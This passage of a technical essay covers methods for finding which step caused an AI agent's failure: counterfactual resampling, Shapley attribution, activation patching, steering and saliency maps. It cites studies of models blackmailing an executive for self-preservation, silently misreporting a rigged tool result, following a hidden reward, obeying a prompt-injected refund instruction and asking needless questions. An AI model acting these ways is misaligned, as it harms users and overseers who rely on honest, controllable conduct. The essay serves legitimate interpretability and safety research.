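The refund rates of 60% and 30% limit the counterfactual answer but do not settle it. Out of 100 equally likely sets of random draws, 60 lead to a refund with the false instruction and 30 do without it. If those 30 are all among the 60, half of the refunds issued with the instruction would have happened without it. If the 30 are all among the other 40, none would have. The probability that this refund needed the instruction is therefore between 50% and 100%, and more reruns cannot narrow the range.

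The answer is exactly 50% if we also assume that the instruction never prevents a refund that would otherwise have happened. This assumption, called monotonicity, fails if the instruction sometimes makes the agent suspicious enough to refuse a refund it would otherwise have given.

The problem gets worse with more than two outcomes. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) consider an action that leads to one of four states with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Another action would have changed these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The first action led to state 2. A computer could have chosen that state by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and checking which state's interval contained it. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number would have led to state 3 under the other action. If they are in the order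 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to state 4. Both orders produce the same probabilities for every action, so no data can show which is right.

State 3 is a strange answer, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome may change from i to j only if the probability of j rises by a larger factor than the probability of i. One mechanism that satisfies the condition is the Gumbel-max model:

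outcome = the j with the largest value of log p_j + g_j

Here p_j is the probability of outcome j, and g_j is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The counterfactual keeps every g_j and changes only the probabilities. In the four-state example, the result is state 2 with probability 0.77 and state 4 with probability 0.23. With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the model gives the refund a probability of 50%.

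Oberst and Sontag used this model to choose episodes for review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and calculated how each would have fared under a new treatment policy. In about 10% of the episodes, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no variable for glucose. Keeping the noise fixed helped the researchers find this episode, but it could not make up for the missing variable.

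### Repeating a language model's random draws

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible token a probability, and software called a sampler picks one at random. An operator can therefore record the random draws instead of inferring them later.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) use a Gumbel-max sampler and save the state of the random number generator at each token. They save it at each token because an edit can change the number of tokens, which would shift every later draw if they only restarted from the same seed. In one test, Meta's Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who chases gold and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The new story departed from the original after a few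 words when they used fresh draws, but followed it for longer when they reused the original draws. Even with the original draws, Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back, so the change of name had affected the ending.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw noise values consistent with a text when only the text survives. The method has to assume a particular sampling mechanism, for the reason Oberst and Sontag gave. If the operator recorded the actual sampler's draws, this assumption is unnecessary and there is a definite answer to what the program would have written. That answer may still depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the sampler lists its vocabulary.

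*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such details matter by comparing pairs of token distributions that differed by 0.18 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The best way of sharing randomness between the two distributions gave the same token 82% of the time. Reusing one random number with a fixed vocabulary order gave the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on vocabulary size and the shape of the distributions. Both methods preserve the probabilities in each run, so the outcome "with the same luck" depends partly on how the sampler works.

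The original episode also becomes less informative as the new run departs from it. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, show that when the two runs have no possible next state in common at a given step, the Gumbel-max calculation returns the resampling probabilities. In the refund case, once the edited agent calls the warehouse, the record contains nothing about how that call would have gone. Their algorithm removes alternative actions that would take the new run too far from the original episode for that episode to be informative.

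For agents, the model has to cover more than the text. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) models the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the final report. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Gumbel-max equations for both the environment and a team's actions.

Hardware can also make a replay vary, even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable token. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because the server's load affected how it grouped the calculations. An exact replay therefore requires control over the server as well as the seed.

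### Causal Agent Replay

Few investigators have that control, so most of them resample. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, works as follows:

1. It records, for each step, the exact context the agent acted on, the action it took and the result the tool returned. The user supplies a function that scores the outcome from 0 to 1, with 1 for a wrong refund, say.
2. It picks a step, keeps everything before it as it was, and intervenes.
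3. It lets the agent continue from there many times with fresh draws.
4. It compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.
5. It repeats this for every step and applies a rule to choose the one that caused the failure.

The tool offers five interventions. It can resample the agent's action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch to another model from that step on. It uses resampling to find the cause, which changes only the random draw.

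Redrawing an early step also redraws the steps that follow it. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and sends the customer a courteous reply. If the tool redraws the lookup, the agent also makes the refund decision again. Some reruns will end without a refund, so the lookup seems to matter even if it had no influence.

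Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which takes the cause to be the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing any later step makes no detectable difference, so the failure was already settled. In a synthetic test with three steps, the rule correctly identified the middle step as decisive.

Mahale tested the rule on a different artificial chain. Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 2 retrieves a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 is a tool call that repeats the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome score is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4. The following effects are for a run in which both values were 1, so the score was 1:

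| Redrawn step | Effect with fresh later draws | Effect with original later draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1: irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3: irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh draws, the first irrelevant step has exactly the same effect as the retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so no number of reruns would distinguish them. Keeping the original draws distinguishes them here, but an effect of zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. Changing the retrieval in such a run, with the draws fixed, raises one half of the score and lowers the other. These changes cancel exactly because the halves have equal weight, so the total effect is zero even though the retrieval directly determines half the score.

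The commitment rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs. With fixed draws, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible. The tool call was the last point at which the outcome could change, and the retrieval made most of the difference. An engineer deciding where to put a final check needs the first answer, and one tracing the source of the error needs the second.

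The rule also depends on sample size. The tool call's effect of −0.05 comes from the one rerun in ten in which it reverses the value. With 20 reruns, about two will show such a reversal, the confidence interval will usually include zero, and the rule will usually select the retrieval. With 1,000 reruns, it will select the tool call, even though the agent hasn't changed. If a late step has even a small chance of rescuing the run, enough reruns will make that step the "cause". Setting a minimum effect size in advance would prevent this.

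### When a failure needs two wrong steps

Suppose a wrong refund requires two errors, and the agent made both. It misjudged the customer's claim and then skipped the check. If we redraw either step, it goes wrong again with probability 0.3. The probability of failure depends on which steps we hold at their original actions:

- Both held: 1
- One held and the other redrawn: 0.3
- Both redrawn: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

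Redrawing either step while holding the other fixed lowers the probability of failure by 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the probability by only 0.91, so the single-step effects count part of the same improvement twice. If each rerun continues from the redrawn step, as in Causal Agent Replay, redrawing the first step also redraws the second. The effects are then 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, and their total rises to 1.61.

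The Shapley value divides the 0.91 without double counting. It adds the steps to the held set one at a time, records how much each raises the probability of failure, and averages over all possible orders. A step raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3 if it comes first and from 0.3 to 1 if it comes second:

½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Each step gets 0.455, for a total of 0.91. Shah tested his tool on a synthetic case with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about 0 for the third step.

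If either error is enough for a failure, redrawing one while holding the other fixed has no effect, a problem known as overdetermination. Redrawing both lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.51, and the Shapley value gives each step half of that reduction, or 0.245. By contrast, the commitment rule selects the later step when the failure needs both errors and the earlier step when either is enough, although the two errors play identical roles in each case.

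Shapley values divide a total among the steps, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1 for both steps when the failure needs both. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible held sets doubles with each additional step. Shah's tool therefore samples some of the orders instead of trying them all.

Some of those sets also produce implausible runs. If we redraw the decision but keep the later tool call fixed, the agent may decide against a refund and then issue it anyway. In Mahale's chain, when a redraw changed the retrieved value, the agent would have made the fixed tool call on its own only about one time in ten. An effect measured this way comes from behaviour the agent would rarely show.

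### Redrawing a step or correcting it

Redrawing a decision can reveal its effect only if the agent's choice varies. If the agent obeys false instructions every time, each redraw gives the same decision, and the measured effect is zero however much the decision mattered. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraws changed the action, because an experiment in which they never did cannot show whether the decision mattered.

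Replacing the action with a correct one avoids this problem. Comparing the two interventions also helps separate bad luck from other explanations. If redrawing the decision usually prevents the refund, the original choice was an unlucky draw. If only a correct replacement prevents it, the agent reliably goes wrong in that situation, and edits to its message, record or instructions can help show why.

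A corrected run may also succeed by luck, because the agent gets another chance at every later step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restores a simulated shop's back office to its state before the chosen step, replaces one action, and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the replacement. With the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations on tasks it had repeatedly failed. Without a placebo, a worthless correction could get credit for those successes. This is a risk for *DoVer* (2025), which tests a suspected error by editing the run at that step and creates only one new run for each edit.

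In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen language models each suggested one correction. Most rewrote the email at step 43, and the best of these rewrites succeeded in five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Looking up a particular order at step 34 succeeded in three of five, compared with none for the placebo. Changing the amount of a refund at step 42 made things worse, with no successes compared with three for the placebo. Five continuations are too few to rank the two successful corrections, but both seem to work even though the corrections are nine steps apart. A successful repair therefore doesn't identify the original mistake, and Canale and Soulis say that their score measures only whether an intervention is effective.

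Their placebo could also help with the side effect in Causal Agent Replay. An investigator could compare runs that redraw a step with runs that keep it and redraw only what follows, instead of with the original outcome. In Mahale's chain, the four effects would then be 0, −0.45, 0 and −0.05. The irrelevant steps drop out, and the comparison doesn't require access to the model's random draws. The result still averages over later chance events, so it shows how much the retrieval usually matters from that point, not what it did in a particular run.

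All of these methods require the investigator to restore the agent's surroundings. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest available evidence about what a step contributed, but warn that a transcript cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible actions or return an external service to its earlier state. Canale and Soulis check that their simulator reproduces every earlier observation exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the problem of deciding which reconstructed situations are good enough to use from that of finding the cause. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools because rerunning a real refund agent would send real money. For web-browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* asks a language model to predict how the corrected run would end, which is a much weaker test than running it.

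### Resampling written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought is also a series of steps, and sometimes it states a motive. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such statements affect what a model does. In its scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which make self-preservation look like the obvious explanation.

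The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled the continuation 100 times from each sentence. Because a model may express the same idea again after a sentence is removed, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted how many interventions this took. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, fewer than for any other kind of sentence.

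Removing these sentences also had almost no effect on the outcome. The outcomes with and without them differed by 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means no difference. With two equally likely outcomes, a value of 0.002 would be a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. A simpler measure that did not account for repetition had shown roughly equal effects for every kind of sentence.

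Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations. They call this a null finding and say it is not definitive, because a motive could influence the model without appearing in its reasoning. The experiment left the emails about the wipe in the prompt, so it tested the stated motive and not the threat itself. Testing the threat would mean editing those emails.

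The researchers also compared ways of changing the reasoning. Sentences they wrote by hand or copied from other chains of thought usually had little effect on blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit its train of thought. A handwritten correction that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the step was unimportant, and the same may be true of an action that an investigator forces on an agent.

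In another experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest, copying one more sentence each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, as the hint influenced which facts the model recalled and how often it reconsidered. A rule that always chooses one step would choose one here too, even though the error built up over many sentences.

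## Testing explanations inside the network

Only an experiment that intervenes inside the network can show whether the refund agent weighs the message and the order record together (model A) or checks the record only when the message gives it no reason to refund (model B). No edit to the conversation can distinguish the two models.

Halpern discusses a simpler case with the same difficulty. A lamp has three switches with three positions each. In one story, it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. In another, it lights if some position is unused. These conditions always hold together, so flipping switches can never show which story is true, and someone would have to open the lamp to find out. If two switches match and the third differs, Halpern thinks the third switch's position is not a cause of the light in the first story, but can reasonably count as one in the second.

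### The experiment that separates models A and B

If we write model A with model B's variables for acting on the message (A_M) and on the record (A_R), the two models differ only in the equation for A_R:

Model A: A_R = R

Model B: A_R = R and not A_M

In both models, A_M = M and F = (A_M or A_R) and not K. In the original run, A_R was therefore 1 if model A is right and 0 if model B is right. The experiment removes the false instruction and holds A_R at whatever value it had in that run.

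| Change to the original run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the false instruction | refund | refund |
| Switch off A_M only | refund | refund |
| Switch off A_R only | refund | refund |
| Remove the false instruction and hold A_R at its original value | refund | no refund |

Under model A, the record contributed in the original run, and its contribution is enough to cause a refund. Under model B, it contributed nothing in that run, and holding A_R at 0 keeps it from causing a refund once the instruction is removed.

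Holding A_R at its actual value follows Halpern's 2015 definition, so if the refund disappears, the false instruction was an actual cause by itself. If an investigator instead took A_R from a different run with a correct record, it would be set to 0 under both models. The refund would then disappear under both, because that experiment applies the looser 2005 definition, and the result could not distinguish the models. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the 2015 definition for explaining what a network predicts.

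### Copying activations between runs

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Activation patching copies some activations from one run into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", those activations were sufficient to cause the shift in the Colosseum prompt.

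The difference between the two prompts determines which parts of the network the experiment can reveal. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre identifies the parts that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian identifies those that store the language. Ablation, which usually replaces activations with zeros, is less specific because it removes all the information they carry.

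For the refund, the procedure would be:

1. In other conversations, without a false instruction, find a part of the network whose activations change with the order record and affect the refund. Settle on this part before returning to the episode.
2. Run the model on the original transcript and save the part's activations.
3. Replace the false instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length, so that positions in the two texts line up.
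4. Run the model on the edited transcript, overwriting the part's activations with the saved ones.
5. Compare the probability of a refund with and without the overwriting.

Choosing the wrong layer can hide the difference between the models. An early layer may only store the word "returned". If the investigator holds that layer fixed, later layers can use the word once the instruction is gone, so the refund persists even under model B. A very late layer may contain the decision itself, so copying it brings back the refund under either model. A refund that persists is therefore weak evidence for model A until the investigator has tried many layers. A refund that disappears at some layer in between is better evidence for model B, as long as the patch hasn't damaged the agent.

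The direction of copying matters too. Copying activations from an innocent conversation into the original shows which parts were necessary for the refund. When either of two parts is enough, as in model A, this test finds neither. Copying from the original into a conversation with an honest message and a correct record shows which parts were sufficient. Either part causes a refund under model A, but only the message part does under model B. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for circuits in which either of two components is enough.

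Because the agent samples its actions, the investigator also has to decide how to measure a partial effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two options' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that causes general damage to the model can also change the difference, so they advise checking each option's logit separately.

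### Reading a state and changing it

Patching changes a network's internal state. Other tools only read it:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as "record stale" and "record correct". It then estimates the label for new activations.
- A word-based lens translates activations into words. The older logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if all layers used the same code. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for changes between layers.
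- A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in ordinary prose, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change at a given layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens calculates

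softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that h generally disposes the model to write. Each entry is a single token, so the lens can miss concepts that need several, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

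None of these readings shows that the agent used the information the tool found. Under model B, a probe might correctly detect information in the network that the item had been returned, even though that information had no influence on the refund. To show influence, an investigator has to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. Besides patching and ablation, researchers use steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations during a run, and weight edits, which change the network itself and so affect every later episode.

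### An agent that asked needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, give a clear case of a readable state that the agent did not use. A user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam. There is only one such draft, but the agent asks which one the user means. It may have misread the request as ambiguous, or it may have registered that the request was clear and asked anyway. The researchers studied five small models in an artificial workspace with three items. Four asked needless questions on 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, on 36%.

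In the first four models, a probe for ambiguity gave nearly the same reading whether the agent asked or acted. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average score was −2.22 when it asked and −2.65 when it acted, where negative means "clear". The researchers then changed the internal ambiguity signal. Pushing it strongly towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma-2-2b. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" in episodes where the agent had acted produced 0 questions in 13 episodes and 1 in 12. The last two samples are small, but the results count against misreading as the explanation for these two models.

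Shifting activations along a different direction, which predicted whether the agent would ask a question, turned 72–100% of needless questions into actions. This required pushing the activations well beyond their average in episodes where the agent acted. Moving them only to that average changed 12–20% of cases in four models and 75% in Phi-4. Random directions changed no cases at the same layers, but the researchers tested them only by moving activations to the average, which hardly shifts them along a random direction. The 72–100% result therefore has no equally strong control.

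Phi-4 seemed to have a different problem. Its ambiguity score averaged −12 when it asked and −41 when it acted, so its needless questions coincided with weaker internal certainty. This fits misreading but doesn't establish it, because the researchers changed the belief in both directions only in Qwen and gemma.

Internal experiments are not always necessary. Zavattari and colleagues had first planned to study agents that repeated a question the user had already answered, which happened in 45–67% of cases across three models. The failure vanished when the surrounding software showed the agent its own earlier question. It makes sense to try changes like this first. In the case of the needless questions, telling Qwen not to ask them increased how often a simulated supervisor had to intervene.

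A failed intervention can also be hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's internal state over its last few tokens of reasoning predicted how settled its next action was, with a rank correlation of 0.771, but interventions on that state did not reliably control the action. The state may have had no influence, or the interventions may have been too crude. It is hard to tell which, because there was no direction known to steer this model for comparison.

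### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Researchers were combining readings with interventions in game-playing agents several years earlier. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on CoinRun that failed about 1 level in 200. The agent had no memory and chose each action from a single image. To find out what it responded to, they used attribution on one of its hidden layers. Their method raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up each activation's effect on the agent's estimate of success. They then grouped the activations into features that appeared to detect coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

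They used these features to examine individual failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent drifted too far to the right in mid-air before the buzzsaw came back into view. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the agent's landing platform had moved off the bottom of the screen. Unlucky random choices of action also often contributed.

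To check that the features did what they seemed to do, the researchers edited the network's weights. If v is the direction of activations for the buzzsaw feature, multiplying by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v before the next layer receives it. Here I is the identity matrix. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed:

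| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the expected kind of failure. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in failures from right-moving enemies in the last row. But the buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the agent. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The weight edit raised buzzsaw failures only about two-fifths as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

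The edits are stronger evidence for the feature labels than for the diagnoses of the three failures. To test the first diagnosis, someone would have to replay that level with the enemy moved away from the buzzsaw and see whether the agent avoids the buzzsaw. The researchers chose the three failures by hand, so they provide little evidence of how often the method succeeds.

### Diagnosing a single answer

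Recent work applies similar methods to individual transcripts from large language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. It might have misread the tool's result, set out to deceive the user, or relied on an answer it had already worked out.

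The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and returned to that answer later. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy between its result and the tool's, rather than planned to deceive. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature affects an output. A feature for "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool.

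That is good support for the third explanation, but gradients only estimate the effect of a change. A more direct test would overwrite the stored 491 with another number and see whether the model reported that number instead. Checking was necessary because the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. They could verify this only for claims about the text the model had read, not for claims about its reasoning. This limit also matters for the internal readings in the Claude Mythos 5 investigation.

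The descriptions can also point to a cause in training. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Retraining without those examples would be a stronger test.

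In another experiment, the researchers changed what the model appeared to believe. A user asked for an odd number, while a system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This supports the view that the reward had influenced the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

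An investigator may want to know where in a long answer an instruction had its effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) changes the prompt but keeps the original response fixed, much as Halpern's definition freezes a variable. It then compares the probabilities the model gives to each next token under the two prompts. This can reveal an influence that the model never mentioned.

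### States that never occur naturally

Patching can create internal states that the network would never reach by itself, and its behaviour in those states may be weak evidence about the original episode. If model B is right, the refund experiment deliberately creates such a state, so Rosenberg and Glymour's objection about abnormal witnesses applies to experiments as well as to the definition.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can push activations outside their natural range. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. The researchers found such departures with three common methods. Some are harmless because later layers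 respond as they would have anyway. Others activate a normally dormant pathway, which can produce the behaviour the investigator expected and so seem to confirm a false explanation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause unnatural behaviour.

This objection can be partly answered in the refund case. If model B is right, the decision depends only on A_M, A_R and K. All three are 0 in the patched run, as they are in an ordinary conversation with an honest message, a correct record and no check. The part of the network that makes the decision would then be receiving a normal combination of values, even though the state of the whole network is unnatural. An investigator can compare activations in the later layers of the patched run with those in ordinary refusals. If they differ greatly,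 the missing refund is poor evidence for model B. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones, though they call this only an initial step.

### Backup components

Networks often contain backup components that become more active when researchers disable others. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling the original component therefore revealed only 30% of its effect, which is usually enough to notice, but a ranking of components by effect would place it too low. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that methods that change one component at a time systematically miss causes when several are each enough to produce the result.

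Model B has a backup of this kind, since the record takes over when the message part is inactive. Holding the backup at its original value solves the problem, but only if the investigator knows where the backup is. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore includes a search for redundant components in its checklist for patching experiments.

Mueller also warns against joining local results into a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Likewise, one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the refund, even though changing the first leaves the refund in place. The first component may still help to explain how the agent came to misread a record. To check this, the investigator should measure its effect on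 the misreading as well as the refund.

### Parts that do not match the explanation

An intervention can also succeed even if researchers have misidentified what it changes. On gemma, Zavattari and colleagues compared the direction that predicted asking with a "style" direction, obtained by instructing the model always or never to ask. At the same mild setting, the first changed 9 of 76 needless questions into actions, and the style direction changed all 76. Gemma's decision may therefore have depended more on the form of the reply than on any judgement about the request. On Qwen, the first direction had the larger effect, changing 15 of 74 questions, while the style direction changed 5.

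More generally, a flexible enough method may find almost any explanation in a network. Grant and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, researchers can match any causal model to a network with a powerful enough nonlinear translation between the two. Models A and B might then both appear to fit.

The best protection against a wrong label is to test it before using it. A part that represents the order record should respond to a changed status in conversations the investigator didn't use to find it, and it should stay the same when only the customer's name or tone changes. A simple translation, such as a single direction, is less likely to match by accident. Patching an unrelated part shows how much any disturbance would affect the refund. If the supposed record part also responds to an angry customer, the investigator could not tell model A from model B by holding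 that part fixed while removing the false instruction, even if the refund disappeared.

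## Saliency maps and the people who read them

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the parts that most affect a network's output. If an agent plays a video game from the screen, an investigator can make a map for every frame and watch the bright patches move. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on such maps, with most of the experiments on Atari games. People readily turn the maps into explanations of what the agent noticed and wanted, but for years hardly anyone tested those explanations.

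### Three ways to make a map

A gradient map measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, give the formula for an agent that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward it can expect from action a when the screen shows s:

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s

Each pixel has one value of w, and pixels with large values appear bright. Gradients are quick to compute, but *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) points out that the tiny pixel changes they are based on may have no physical meaning in the game.

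Their own perturbation method blurs a small region and measures how the output changes. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it, the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

and the brightness of that point is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of raw scores the network gives to the possible actions. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain without adding the sharp edges that a grey square would. A second map uses the critic's estimate of future reward instead of the action scores.

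Iyer and colleagues' object maps treat each ghost or pellet as a unit. A program finds the object by comparing the screen with a stored picture, paints over it in the background colour, and calculates

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive value means that the agent's estimate is higher with the object present.

The perturbation and object methods are but-for tests that change one region at a time, so they can miss a cause when the agent gets the same information elsewhere. Most of their edits also distort the image without changing the game's state.

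### From a bright patch to an intention

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they at first thought the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. In the saliency maps, the agent's paddle was bright as the ball approached, but the ball was dark. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that reliably beat this predictable opponent.

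The same map could also come from an agent that was tracking the ball. The agent had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame, so if it had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, it would hardly react to the blur. Changing the ball's direction in mid-flight could separate the two explanations. An agent following a fixed series of actions should miss the ball, while one tracking it should adjust.

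People typically make several inferences when they interpret a saliency map. For example, a viewer who sees a bright gap in a wall of bricks may infer that the agent is attending to the gap, then that it recognises the gap as a tunnel, and finally that it is trying to hit the ball through it. The map supports only the claim that changing those pixels would change the output.

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. In all 46, researchers took brightness as a sign of the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. One of the untested claims was that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance", because the bright area moved from the cars to the mileage counter shortly before the agent reached its target.

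Another claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could refute a claim about what an agent misunderstood. The claim would become testable if it included a prediction, such as that the agent treats divers and enemies alike wherever they appear.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

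Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and looked for popular or surprising patterns in saliency maps of the agents' play. They then edited the game state and made new gradient, perturbation and object maps.

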